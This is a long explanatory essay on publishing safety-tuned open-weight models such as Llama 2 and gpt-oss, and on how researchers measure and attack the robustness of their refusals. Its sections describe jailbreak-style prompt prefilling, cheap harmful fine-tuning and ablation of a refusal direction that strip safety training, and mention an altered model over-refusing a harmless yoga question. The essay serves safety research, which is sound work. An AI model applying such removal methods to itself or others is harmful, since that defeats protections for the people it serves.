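# Releasing safety-tuned AI models so that outsiders can test how robust their safety training is

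## Safety-tuned models and the argument for releasing them

A safety-tuned language model is one trained to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. Some developers publish such models so that anyone can download, run and change them. Meta did so with Llama 2 in July 2023, and OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025. One argument for publication is that outside researchers can attack the safety training and learn how much it withstands. The main objection is that the same access lets anyone remove the safety training at little cost.

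### How a base model becomes a safety-tuned one

What a language model writes depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 2, which has billions of them, is a convenient example because Meta described in detail how it was made. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, began with pretraining, in which the model is trained to predict the next word or word fragment across 2 trillion such fragments of public text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it but has not been trained to answer questions well or to refuse any of them.

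Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write prompts and good answers to them, and further training adjusts the model's weights until it produces similar answers. Meta stopped at 27,540 examples after finding that a small, carefully made set gave better results than millions of lower-quality examples from other sources. For safety, annotators wrote prompts that might elicit harmful answers, then wrote safe answers to them.

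After a few thousand safety examples of this sort, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators wrote a prompt, compared two answers from different versions of the model, and picked the better one or, in the safety sessions, the safer one. Meta collected more than a million such choices and used them to train reward models, which give a single score to any pair of prompt and answer. The training of a reward model minimises

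−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where r is the score, x the prompt, a the answer that the annotator chose, b the answer that the annotator rejected, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the chosen answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin. Meta built one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict. It then had the chat model generate answers, scored them, and trained the model towards the high-scoring ones, through five successive versions.

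Safety fine-tuning is the part of this process that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. When Meta asked an early version for a scam email requesting $10,000, the model wrote one with a story about a robbery abroad. The final version declined and explained why. On a standard test of toxic language, the 70-billion-weight base model gave toxic output 24.6% of the time and the chat version 0.01%. Meta had deliberately left toxic text in the pretraining data, partly so that people could tune the base model for jobs such as detecting hate speech. It warned that anyone deploying the base model should add their own safety measures.

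### What changes when the weights are public

Most people reach a closed model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets software send text to the developer's computers and get text back. The weights stay with the developer, who can watch for misuse, block an account or patch the model. Some developers also sell a fine-tuning API, through which customers can train the model further on their own data without seeing its weights.

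In an open-weight release, the developer makes the model's weights available to download. Most such releases leave out the training data and training code, so calling them "open source" is imprecise. According to *Background*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the developer then cannot see what users do with the model, and cannot withdraw access because people who have downloaded the weights can pass them on. Users can also train the model further for much less than it would cost to build one, whether to add a language the developer neglected or to remove the safeguards. NTIA also describes intermediate options, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in stages while people look for problems.

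A researcher testing safety training through an ordinary API can try prompts and see which ones get a harmful answer. With the weights, the researcher can also train the model on new examples and see when it stops refusing, or record and alter its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Changes to weights or activations that weaken the safety training are called tampering, whether deliberate or accidental. A downloaded model also stays the same over time, so other researchers can repeat the experiment.

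### Llama 2 and Meta's reasons

Meta published Llama 2 as a base model and as a safety-tuned model, Llama 2-Chat, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. It also trained a 34-billion-weight size and reported test results for it, but published neither version. Meta said in a footnote that it was delaying this release "due to a lack of time to sufficiently red team". Red-teaming a model means deliberately attacking it to find where it fails. More than 350 people had red-teamed Llama 2, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, and Meta tracked progress by how many successful attack prompts a tester could write in an hour.

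In the paper's introduction, Touvron and colleagues presented the release as a remedy for secrecy about fine-tuning. They wrote that the companies behind ChatGPT, Bard and Claude had spent heavily on this step without making it transparent or easy to reproduce, "limiting progress within the community to advance AI alignment research". (Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.) They hoped their openness would let others reproduce fine-tuned models and keep making them safer. They also said they believed that open release, "when done safely, will be a net benefit to society".

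The sentence closest to the robustness argument comes much later, in a passage on release strategy. Meta called on the whole AI community, including universities, governments and companies, to "rigorously analyze and expose the risks of current AI systems" and to develop remedies for misuse. The rest of the passage is about wider access to the technology, faster innovation and lower costs for small businesses. Meta invited outsiders to red-team in a remark about models that use external tools such as calculators, but it did not list testing the chat models' refusals as a separate reason for publishing their weights. That argument is a fair extension of what Meta wrote, and other people have since made it more directly.

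Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model, which it had tested least. That decision fits poorly with the extended version of the argument, because a developer that relied on outsiders to find the flaws would have had the most to learn from releasing that model. In practice, Meta treated its own red teaming as a condition of release and outside scrutiny as an addition.

### Who else has made the argument

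Among developers, OpenAI came nearest to making this argument. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), it said it hoped its two open-weight models would "help accelerate safety training and alignment research across the industry". To that end, it launched a red-teaming challenge for researchers, developers and enthusiasts, with a $500,000 prize fund, and promised to publish a test set built from the confirmed findings. In the same announcement, OpenAI conceded that adversaries may be able to fine-tune the models for malicious purposes.

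NTIA, a government agency, made the argument most directly in *Public Safety*, another chapter of the 2024 report. It wrote that access to the weights is insufficient for exhaustive testing but "necessary for most useful testing of foundation models" (large general models on which people build applications). According to NTIA, external auditors may learn something about a model's robustness, the developer may use it to improve the next version, and other developers may learn which weaknesses to avoid. NTIA gave no case in which this had happened.

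The most recent version of the argument comes from China. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, lists "realistic red-teaming" among the benefits of open weights, because testers can use the same public tools as an attacker. It adds that outsiders can check a developer's safety claims against the model's actual behaviour. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the document also states plainly that safeguards are easy to strip. The academic paper *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the most capable of its time.

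Several other sources support the broader claim that openness helps safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) grants that open-weight models "can be studied more easily for safety research", but does not mention what safety-tuned weights in particular add. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar point about researchers detecting flaws. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article mostly about the risk of misuse, acknowledges that open weights let independent researchers "stress-test AI systems directly". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) records a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University convened in San Francisco. The meeting was about openness as a way of doing safety work, with shared tools and wider participation, which is a separate question from whether a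 company should publish a particular chat model.

*Open source AI has been vital for alignment* (2023), a researcher's blog post, makes the fullest early case for openness, but it has the same limit. It starts from the view that progress on alignment will come from many people tinkering with real models, which requires weights they are free to alter. The writer guessed that the largest laboratories each had no more than about 50 people working on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and that these people tended to pursue similar ideas, while universities and hobbyists were far more numerous and varied. The writer also argued that if nobody had released a large model after 2019, most research on the internals of language models would not exist, because people had done it on GPT-2 and Llama.

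But GPT-2 had no safety fine-tuning, and the burst of outside work on RLHF that the post credits to the first Llama also began from a base model, which outsiders fine-tuned themselves. So even if every example in the post is right, publishing base models could be enough. The case for publishing *safety-tuned* weights also requires that outsiders can learn something from a developer's own safety training that they could not learn from their own cheaper imitations. Meta's figures make that plausible, since few university groups can pay for a million human comparisons.

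### The argument in six premises

Nobody has set the argument out in full, but the statements above supply most of its parts. It runs as follows.

1. Outsiders must test safety training for anyone to know how robust it is.
2. Some of the necessary tests require the weights.
3. Tests of this kind have produced knowledge and corrected errors.
4. The knowledge applies to the models that matter.
5. No less risky form of access would serve as well.
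6. The gain outweighs the harm done by people who remove the safety training.

If all six hold for a particular model, its developer has a good reason to publish the safety-tuned weights. If only the first four hold, the argument supports giving researchers access to the weights but not releasing them publicly.

Meta offered some support for the need for outside testing (premise 1). Even after hundreds of people had attacked Llama 2, it wrote that its testing, all of it in English, "has not — and could not — cover all scenarios". But a developer can do extensive testing itself. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained its own model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and three independent expert groups reviewed the method. The premise therefore holds only if outsiders find things that the developer misses, or establish things that nobody would accept on the developer's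 word.

Premise 2, that some tests need the weights, is hard to deny, because nobody can alter a model's activations through a text box. Tse and colleagues explain that testing with prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, while tampering with the model gives a better estimate. Researchers have tampered with closed models through fine-tuning APIs, however, so not every tampering test needs the weights. If a model will only ever be available through an API, attackers are limited to what the API permits, and the model's resistance to other kinds of tampering may matter little unless somebody steals the weights.

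The general statements do not provide evidence about the record so far (premise 3), so it has to come from particular experiments. NTIA gave one example, that Llama 2 had enabled research on RLHF, and immediately noted that OpenAI, a company with closed models, had introduced the technique. That example concerns research on a training method and does not show whether published weights have ever corrected a false belief about the robustness of safety training.

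Premise 4 is that findings transfer to the models that matter, which for many purposes means the most capable closed ones. NTIA supports this with evidence that a method for getting around Llama 2's refusals also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. It listed this as a risk, because open models are easier to experiment on and attackers can use them to work out how to break closed ones. Both sides of the debate therefore share the premise, and the better findings transfer, the more useful open models are to both researchers and attackers. The 2023 blog post's conclusion depended on open models staying well behind those of the leading laboratories, and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the lag is only 6 to 12 months. A small lag makes results on open models more relevant to the frontier, but it also makes an open model without safeguards more dangerous.

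Alternatives to public release (premise 5) already exist. Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered broader access and an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Advocates of public release have to show that such an arrangement would lose something important, perhaps because the developer chooses who gets access, or because the useful discoveries come from people nobody would have thought to vet.

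The final weighing (premise 6) depends on what experts call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what closed models and other technologies already pose. OpenAI measured part of this risk in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. The deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss did worse than the company's closed model o3 and added at most a little to the biological abilities of existing open models. These results contributed to the decision to publish gpt-oss, but they cover only the risk side of the weighing, since OpenAI put no figure on the research gain. NTIA applied the same marginal standard to benefits as to risks, counting only what a future release would add beyond the weights already in circulation. By that standard, what researchers learned from Llama 2 supports the next release only if that release would teach them something new.

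One objection to releasing safety-tuned models is that anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its safety training, and nobody can recall the copies. One of several removal studies from 2023 put the cost at under $200 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Customers of a fine-tuning API can attack closed models in the same way, but removal is "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public", according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

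The objection bears most directly on the balance of gain and harm (6). It also challenges the claim that no safer form of access would do (5), because permanent harm makes even an imperfect alternative look attractive. It does not show that outside tests are unnecessary (1), that prompts alone suffice (2) or that findings fail to transfer (4). Outsiders experimenting on weights that Meta had published discovered how cheaply safety training can be removed, so the objection is itself part of the research record (3) that supports release. But if the same method works just as easily on every new model, researchers will learn less about removal from each further release.

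## What robustness means and how it is measured

People who call a model's safety training robust may mean that the model keeps refusing harmful requests when users try to trick it with hostile prompts, after somebody deliberately tampers with its weights or activations, or after a customer trains it further for an ordinary purpose, such as answering tax questions. Developers mostly test with hostile prompts, and a model can pass those tests and still lose its refusals once its weights change.

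### Hostile prompts, tampering and ordinary training

In Meta's own evaluation, Llama 2-Chat gave unsafe answers to hostile prompts about as often as the other models tested, including ChatGPT, or less often. Touvron and colleagues collected about 2,000 such prompts, including 623 multi-turn conversations, and had three people rate each answer. They counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of the three raters judged it so. Meta cautioned that its content standards probably favoured its own models.

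In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained the 7-billion-weight chat model on a small set of harmful requests and answers. This largely undid its safety training, and the model then complied with harmful requests that were not in the set. Fine-tuning the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API had the same effect and cost less than $0.20.

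Qi and colleagues also trained both models on general collections of instructions and answers that had no harmful purpose. This made both models less safe, but by a smaller amount than deliberate tampering did. Harmless training can also reduce harmful answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight chat models on several harmless datasets. One of them, Qwen-3-4B, gave harmful answers to 27.0% of the test requests before training and 8.5% after training on school mathematics.

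A model that withstands all tampering up to some budget must also survive ordinary training within that budget, because an attacker could use the same harmless data. But a model that survives ordinary training may still fail against an attacker who chooses data to damage its safety training. A model that is hard to retrain could still be easy to trick with a prompt.

### Meta's count of successful prompts per hour

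The hourly count of successful attack prompts that Meta kept during red teaming was also its definition of robustness, which it called γ (gamma):

γ = violating prompts found ÷ person-hours of testing

A lower γ therefore means a more robust model. Over several rounds of red teaming and retraining, γ for the 7-billion-weight model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The average time a tester needed for one success (60 minutes divided by γ) rose from about 33 minutes to about 2 hours 13 minutes. On average, each new version also refused 90% of the prompts that had worked on earlier ones.

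This is a sensible measure for a chatbot on a website because it expresses the difficulty of an attack as human effort, which a developer can compare with the effort an attacker might be willing to make. But it depends on the testers, since a more skilled group would have found more violations per hour in the same model.

But all those hours were spent writing prompts for a model whose weights stayed fixed. Someone who downloads the model and removes its safety training can use plain requests instead of searching for a clever prompt. If they make one harmful request a minute and the model complies with all of them, its γ is 60. The original 0.45 would be the same whether removing the safety training cost ten dollars or ten million.

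Even a complete record of a model's answers would not show how robust it is to further training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a small language model from which they had removed an ability. The two gave identical outputs, but one took 280 training steps to recover the ability and the other took 25. This was a single pair of runs on a tiny model, with a harmless ability, but it is enough to show that models that behave identically when prompted can differ about elevenfold in how fast training changes them.

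According to Casper and colleagues, the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tests of how the model behaves after tampering, and little infrastructure exists for running such tests. When a model is released, outsiders therefore often have only the results of prompt-based tests to judge its robustness by.

### Defining tamper resistance and removal cost

A definition has to cover what an attacker can spend and what the attacker wants to end up with. Let θ stand for the released model and a for some act of tampering, which turns it into a changed model a(θ). The definition then needs three measurements:

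- c(a), the cost of the tampering, in money or computing time;
- H, the harmful-compliance score, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model carries out;
- U, the model's score on a test of general abilities.

For a budget B, the worst case is the highest harmful-compliance score that any affordable tampering can reach while keeping at least 90% of the model's abilities:

W(B) = max { H(a(θ)) : c(a) ≤ B and U(a(θ)) ≥ 0.9 × U(θ) }

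The lower W(B) is, the more tamper-resistant the model is at that budget. Removal cost turns the question round. It fixes a score h and asks for the smallest budget that reaches it:

C(h) = min { c(a) : H(a(θ)) ≥ h and U(a(θ)) ≥ 0.9 × U(θ) }

The same curve shows both the removal cost and W. If the removal cost for a score of 80% is $500, then W($500) is at least 80%, and W is below 80% for any smaller budget. W never falls as B grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still do anything that a smaller budget allows.

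The 90% condition excludes attacks that badly damage the model's abilities. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use the same limit in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for such tests. They had found that maximising harmful compliance alone cut one model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. The 90% figure is a convention. A fraudster who needs fluent emails may tolerate a large loss of mathematical ability, while somebody who wants help with advanced chemistry may not tolerate even a 10% loss.

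Researchers also have to choose a unit for measuring the attacker's effort. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use training steps, counting the fewest that any attack in a stated family needs to reach a threshold. They point out that this count excludes whatever the attacker does before training begins, so anyone who wants the total computation has to add that work separately. Measuring in money covers both the preparation and the training, but the figure for the same attack falls as computing gets cheaper.

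### Why tests can refute a claim of robustness but never prove it

W and C cover every possible way of tampering with a model, including ways nobody has thought of, but a tester tries only some of them. The highest score found in testing is therefore a lower bound on W, because an untried method might score higher. Likewise, the cost of the cheapest successful method found so far is an upper bound on C, because a cheaper one may exist. The figure of under $200 for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat is such an upper bound.

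This example uses invented numbers to show how the bounds move. Suppose a developer releases a model that complies with 2% of harmful requests and scores 60 on a test of abilities, so a tampered version must score at least 54 to count. The developer has tried to break the model three times, and two outside teams then try once each.

| Tester (invented data) | Cost | Harmful compliance afterwards | Ability score afterwards |
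|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, attempt 1 | $100 | 10% | 59 |
| Developer, attempt 2 | $1,000 | 15% | 57 |
| Developer, attempt 3 | $1,000 | 95% | 30 |
| Outside team A | $600 | 85% | 57 |
| Outside team B | $150 | 82% | 55 |

The developer's third attempt fails the ability condition, so the developer uses the remaining evidence to announce that an attacker with $1,000 can raise harmful compliance only to 15%. Team A disproves this by showing that the worst case at $1,000 is at least 85% and that reaching 80% costs at most $600. Team B doesn't change the bound on the worst case at $1,000, but it lowers the upper bound on removal cost to $150. If ten more teams then try and fail, neither bound changes, and the true removal cost might still be $150 or much less, such as $5.

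In image recognition research, weak attacks made many defences look more robust than they were. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-examined five published defences against small changes to a picture that make a program misclassify it. One defence's accuracy fell from 75% in the original tests to zero under a stronger attack. Three others fell below 10%. For the fifth, they could conclude only that its true accuracy under attack was below the 47% they had started from. They used the term "obscurity" for the gap between a model's true risk and the risk that a particular attack uncovers. Since no attack can uncover more risk than there is, the error always makes the model look safer.

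This limits what outside testing can deliver (premise 1). Outsiders can show that a model is less robust than somebody believed, but they cannot establish how robust it is. That is still valuable, especially if the outsiders think differently from the developer. A hundred teams that all ran the developer's own test would not lower the upper bound on the model's robustness.

Repeated failure to break a model is some evidence of robustness, provided that the attempts were good ones. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, a 2022 paper on image classifiers, describes a way to check this. The researchers altered a defended model so that a successful attack was certain to exist, then ran the original test on it. If the test found no successful attack, its failure against the real defence meant very little. Testers could apply the same check to tampering tests. It would expose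 weak tests, but could not show that a strong test had covered everything.

A mathematical proof could in principle guarantee robustness, which tests cannot, but nobody has one for this problem. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, found that no existing method of making weights resist training came with a theoretical guarantee. They built one that provably slows training, but the guarantee holds only if nobody tries to get round the method. They also proved that an attacker who knows enough can restore the original speed with modest overhead, and that this limit applies to a broad class of similar methods.

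### What a defence would have to achieve

Safety training that takes a lot of effort to remove is not necessarily a good defence, since a developer could make removal difficult by releasing a model that is useless for everything. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) proposes four conditions for calling a model immunized. The conditions use a measure of harmfulness, f, and a threshold, φ, which is the most harmfulness the defender will accept.

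The condition they call resistance has a strong and a weak form. A strongly resistant model stays at or below the threshold however long an attacker trains it:

f(model after t training steps) ≤ φ, for every t

A weakly resistant model eventually crosses the threshold, but only after more training steps than the attacker's budget allows. Weak resistance therefore measures how hard the safety training is to remove, counted in steps. *Representation Noising* (2024), which tested whether a defence met these conditions, restated resistance as maximising the minimum number of steps that a successful attack needs.

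Stability requires the immunized model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the original did. It limits the damage that the defender does before release, whereas the 90% condition in the definition above limits the damage that the attacker does.

Generalization requires a defence built with one set of harmful examples to also hold against examples that were not used to build it, because the defender will not have the attacker's data. The new examples can come from the same domain or, in a harder test, from a different one. For example, a researcher could build the defence without any examples about animal abuse and then attack the model with such examples.

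Trainability, the only optional condition, requires that the model can still learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as before. A defence could stop attackers without meeting this condition, but the paper predicts that people who want to train the model for harmless purposes would then try to undo the defence, and attackers would benefit from their work.

Rosati and colleagues (2024) advised setting the threshold in these conditions at the harmfulness of the original safety-tuned model before any attack. They did not think a model should count as defended if it was merely less harmful after an attack than an undefended model would be. They also asked researchers to attack their own defences using knowledge of how those defences work, and to report what breaks them.

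Researchers still test for most of the properties on this list. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) measured resistance, preserved usefulness and trainability for a new method, and concluded that the method "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". This is weak resistance, and the method also somewhat reduced general performance.

The framework has gaps, some of which its limitations section lists. It covers only supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights. It also defines resistance only against harmful data, so a model could meet all four conditions and still lose its refusals when a customer trains it on harmless data. The definition of W(B) above avoids this gap because it counts any change to the model, whatever the data or motive, but that makes W(B) much harder to estimate.

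### Why the scores mislead

The reasoning about bounds assumes that each score is correct. If a test overstates how harmful a tampered model has become, an outsider can wrongly conclude that the model's safety training has failed. Searching for the worst case makes this error more likely, because the highest result from forty noisy tests will tend to be inflated by chance.

To avoid reading tens of thousands of answers by hand, researchers usually have another language model judge them, which is one source of error. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used a standard set of 440 unsafe requests and a judge that marks each one as fulfilled or not. When asked for insults to use on a relative at dinner, a fine-tuned version of Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B produced a vague remark about the economy, while a fine-tuned Mistral model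 produced a list of real insults. The judge marked both answers as fulfilled, but a separate tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1 gave the first 0.04 and the second 0.90.

A model can refuse less often while also giving fewer harmful answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored the same models with a judge of compliance and with Llama Guard, a Meta model that flags harmful content. The compliance rate was generally higher than the rate of harmful answers, because the models often gave safe answers that were not refusals. As training went on, their smallest model complied more often overall while its share of harmful answers fell, so a researcher who measured only refusals would have reported that safety was getting worse.

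A different error occurs when models lose abilities in training, because safety classifiers can mistake incoherent answers for harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained some models on multiple-choice science questions, and the models overfitted to the format. One version of Qwen-3-4B answered safety questions mostly with single characters. Llama Guard labelled many of these answers unsafe, although a single letter such as "C" contains no harmful information. On average, models with less coherent text appeared more harmful. The researchers recommend measuring coherence whenever safety is measured.

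Chance also affects measured robustness. Fraser and colleagues trained two small models on two harmless general-purpose datasets and saved 150 checkpoints in all. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes chance details of training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. That is a difference of about 40 requests out of 440 between models that a paper would describe identically.

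Results also depend on sampling temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word. Fraser and colleagues found that the Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. At 0.7, the same fine-tuned model could respond to the same request for racist abuse with a rebuke one time and the abuse another time. An attacker can repeat a request, so testing only one answer per request understates what the model will do.

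They also tested whether the content of the training data mattered by training a Llama model on its own answers to the questions in each dataset instead of the human-written ones. The result was far less harmful, which suggests that unfamiliar content causes most of the damage. It also means that "we fine-tuned the model on harmless data" is too vague a description to compare one experiment with another.

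The study describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its download links lead to the base versions. If the team used the base versions, the rise in harmfulness after training is weak evidence that the models lost safety training, because they had little of it to begin with. The differences between seeds and temperatures would be valid either way.

Small test sets make the noise worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports two runs of the same defence with identical settings. After the attack, one version refused 20% of requests and the other 40%, a difference of two answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. It recommends at least three samples per prompt, or at least ten before a deployment decision.

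The choice of harmful requests can reverse the result of a safety test. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, the model was safer than the original when tested on one set of requests and less safe on another.

Noise of this size from the choice of seed or temperature cannot explain the most dramatic removal results, such as one cited by Fraser and colleagues in which refusals fell from 100% to about 1%. It does make many comparisons between defences doubtful, since a lead of five or ten points in a single run could disappear in the next.

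Researchers can repeat runs more easily when they have the model's weights. Fraser and colleagues tried some of their experiments on OpenAI's closed GPT-4o-mini through its fine-tuning API, where one training run on the larger dataset cost $37.95. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of ten questions in the safety test, and they had to finish without those questions. The results followed a very different pattern from the open models' results. They suspected that OpenAI was applying extra safety measures during training or when the model answered, but they could not check this from outside.

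## What released models have shown about how safety training works

When a developer publishes both a base model and its safety-tuned version, researchers can compare the two, or change one part of a model and see how its behavior changes. Most of the early work used Llama 2, and much of it tried to explain why further training on harmless data weakens safety.

### Safety lost through harmless training

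Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass on each of two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, Alpaca and Dolly. Before and after this training, they gave the model 330 harmful requests based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% with Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% with Dolly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly.

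Fine-tuning weakened the models' safety more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other topics, whichever harmless dataset the researchers used. Developers' safety data may have covered those topics less well, although the pretraining text could also be responsible. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

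OpenAI's fine-tuning API was enough to reveal the problem in GPT-3.5, but looking for its cause required the weights.

Other researchers have since repeated the result many times. *SafeTune* (2026), a paper on a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, cites replications across several open-weight model families. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) extends the result to three models that take sound as input. Fine-tuning them on harmless recordings selected for this effect raised their rate of compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much fine-tuning can improve a model's abilities without making it less safe.

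These results come from the laboratory, and the damage appears milder in models that people publish. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, scored eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model, and four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model. Their safety score runs from 0 to 100 and averages results on five sets of harmful requests. The Llama group scored 4.9 points lower than the original on average, while the Qwen group scored 0.7 points higher. They concluded that the damage was "not a uniform safety collapse".

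Even the Llama average overstates the effect of ordinary fine-tuning. One of the eight models is Meta's own base model, which never had the safety training. That model and one other account for about four-fifths of the total loss, and the remaining six lost only 1.25 points on average. Individual models varied far more than the averages suggest. A Qwen derivative for coding lost 13.5 points, while another, built to call software functions, gained 18.5 but also refused many more harmless requests.

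Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe variants, so their sample was not random. Their judges were three language models, which agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of the answers. The original Llama model scored just 55.8 on safety, which left little room for the score to fall, and a version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points lower. A score that changes so little after deliberate removal may also miss accidental damage. The 2023 finding is therefore still a warning that harmless training can weaken safety, but not grounds for expecting that it usually will.

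### The first few words of an answer

An explanation came from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and of Gemma-7B, a Google model, one token at a time. (A token is a word or word fragment.) At each point in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The comparison measures how far the chat model's probabilities have moved from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

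D(k) = Σ p(v) × log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

Here p(v) is the probability the chat model gives to token v at position k, q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Both models receive the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of an answer. D(k) is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

In an invented example, an answer can start with only two tokens, "I" (as in "I cannot") and "Sure". The chat model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, so the divergence is about 1.76. Further into the answer, the chat model splits its probability 60–40 between two tokens and the base model splits it 50–50, so the divergence is only about 0.02.

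Qi, Panda and colleagues measured how much chat models' token predictions diverged from those of their base models along 330 harmful answers that another model had written in advance. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted its continuation much as the base models did.

Two other tests supported this reading. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, although it had received no safety training. When they started the chat model's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time. With the first forty tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

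The researchers traced the problem to how developers train models. People who write example answers for training do not write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once these reliably open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful continuations that would earn a penalty. This also helps explain why further training damages safety so much. When the researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples, its predictions changed most at the opening tokens.

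The comparison needed the weights of both the base model and the chat model, because an ordinary API returns text rather than the full list of probabilities. But the divergence between the models reflects the chat model's training to follow instructions as well as its training to refuse. The tests with altered openings do not depend on this divergence, so they are better evidence.

Later work has narrowed the result without overturning it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal that an answer is harmful grows clearer as the answer goes on. Safety training therefore has a shallow effect on what the model writes, but the information needed to stop is still available deeper in the answer.

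### One direction in the activations, or several

A model's activations at any moment are a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular pattern of change across all the numbers. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, they found one direction that refusal largely depended on.

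"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested whether one direction in a model's activations controls refusal, by changing the activations and counting refusals. Removing the direction made the models stop refusing most of a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma replied that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The experiment was only possible with access to the models' weights, and people have since used the finding to remove refusals from published models.

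The effect varied by model family. In a separate test with each developer's default instructions in place, the altered Qwen models complied with about 80% of harmful requests and the altered Llama 2 models with 4% to 23%, so something besides the one direction was still producing refusals in Llama 2.

Later research has found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies sets of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions, in every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked at 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions too vague to answer and of requests that assume the model has a body. They compared the directions for these kinds by cosine similarity, which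 is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the kinds of refusal overlapped but were distinct.

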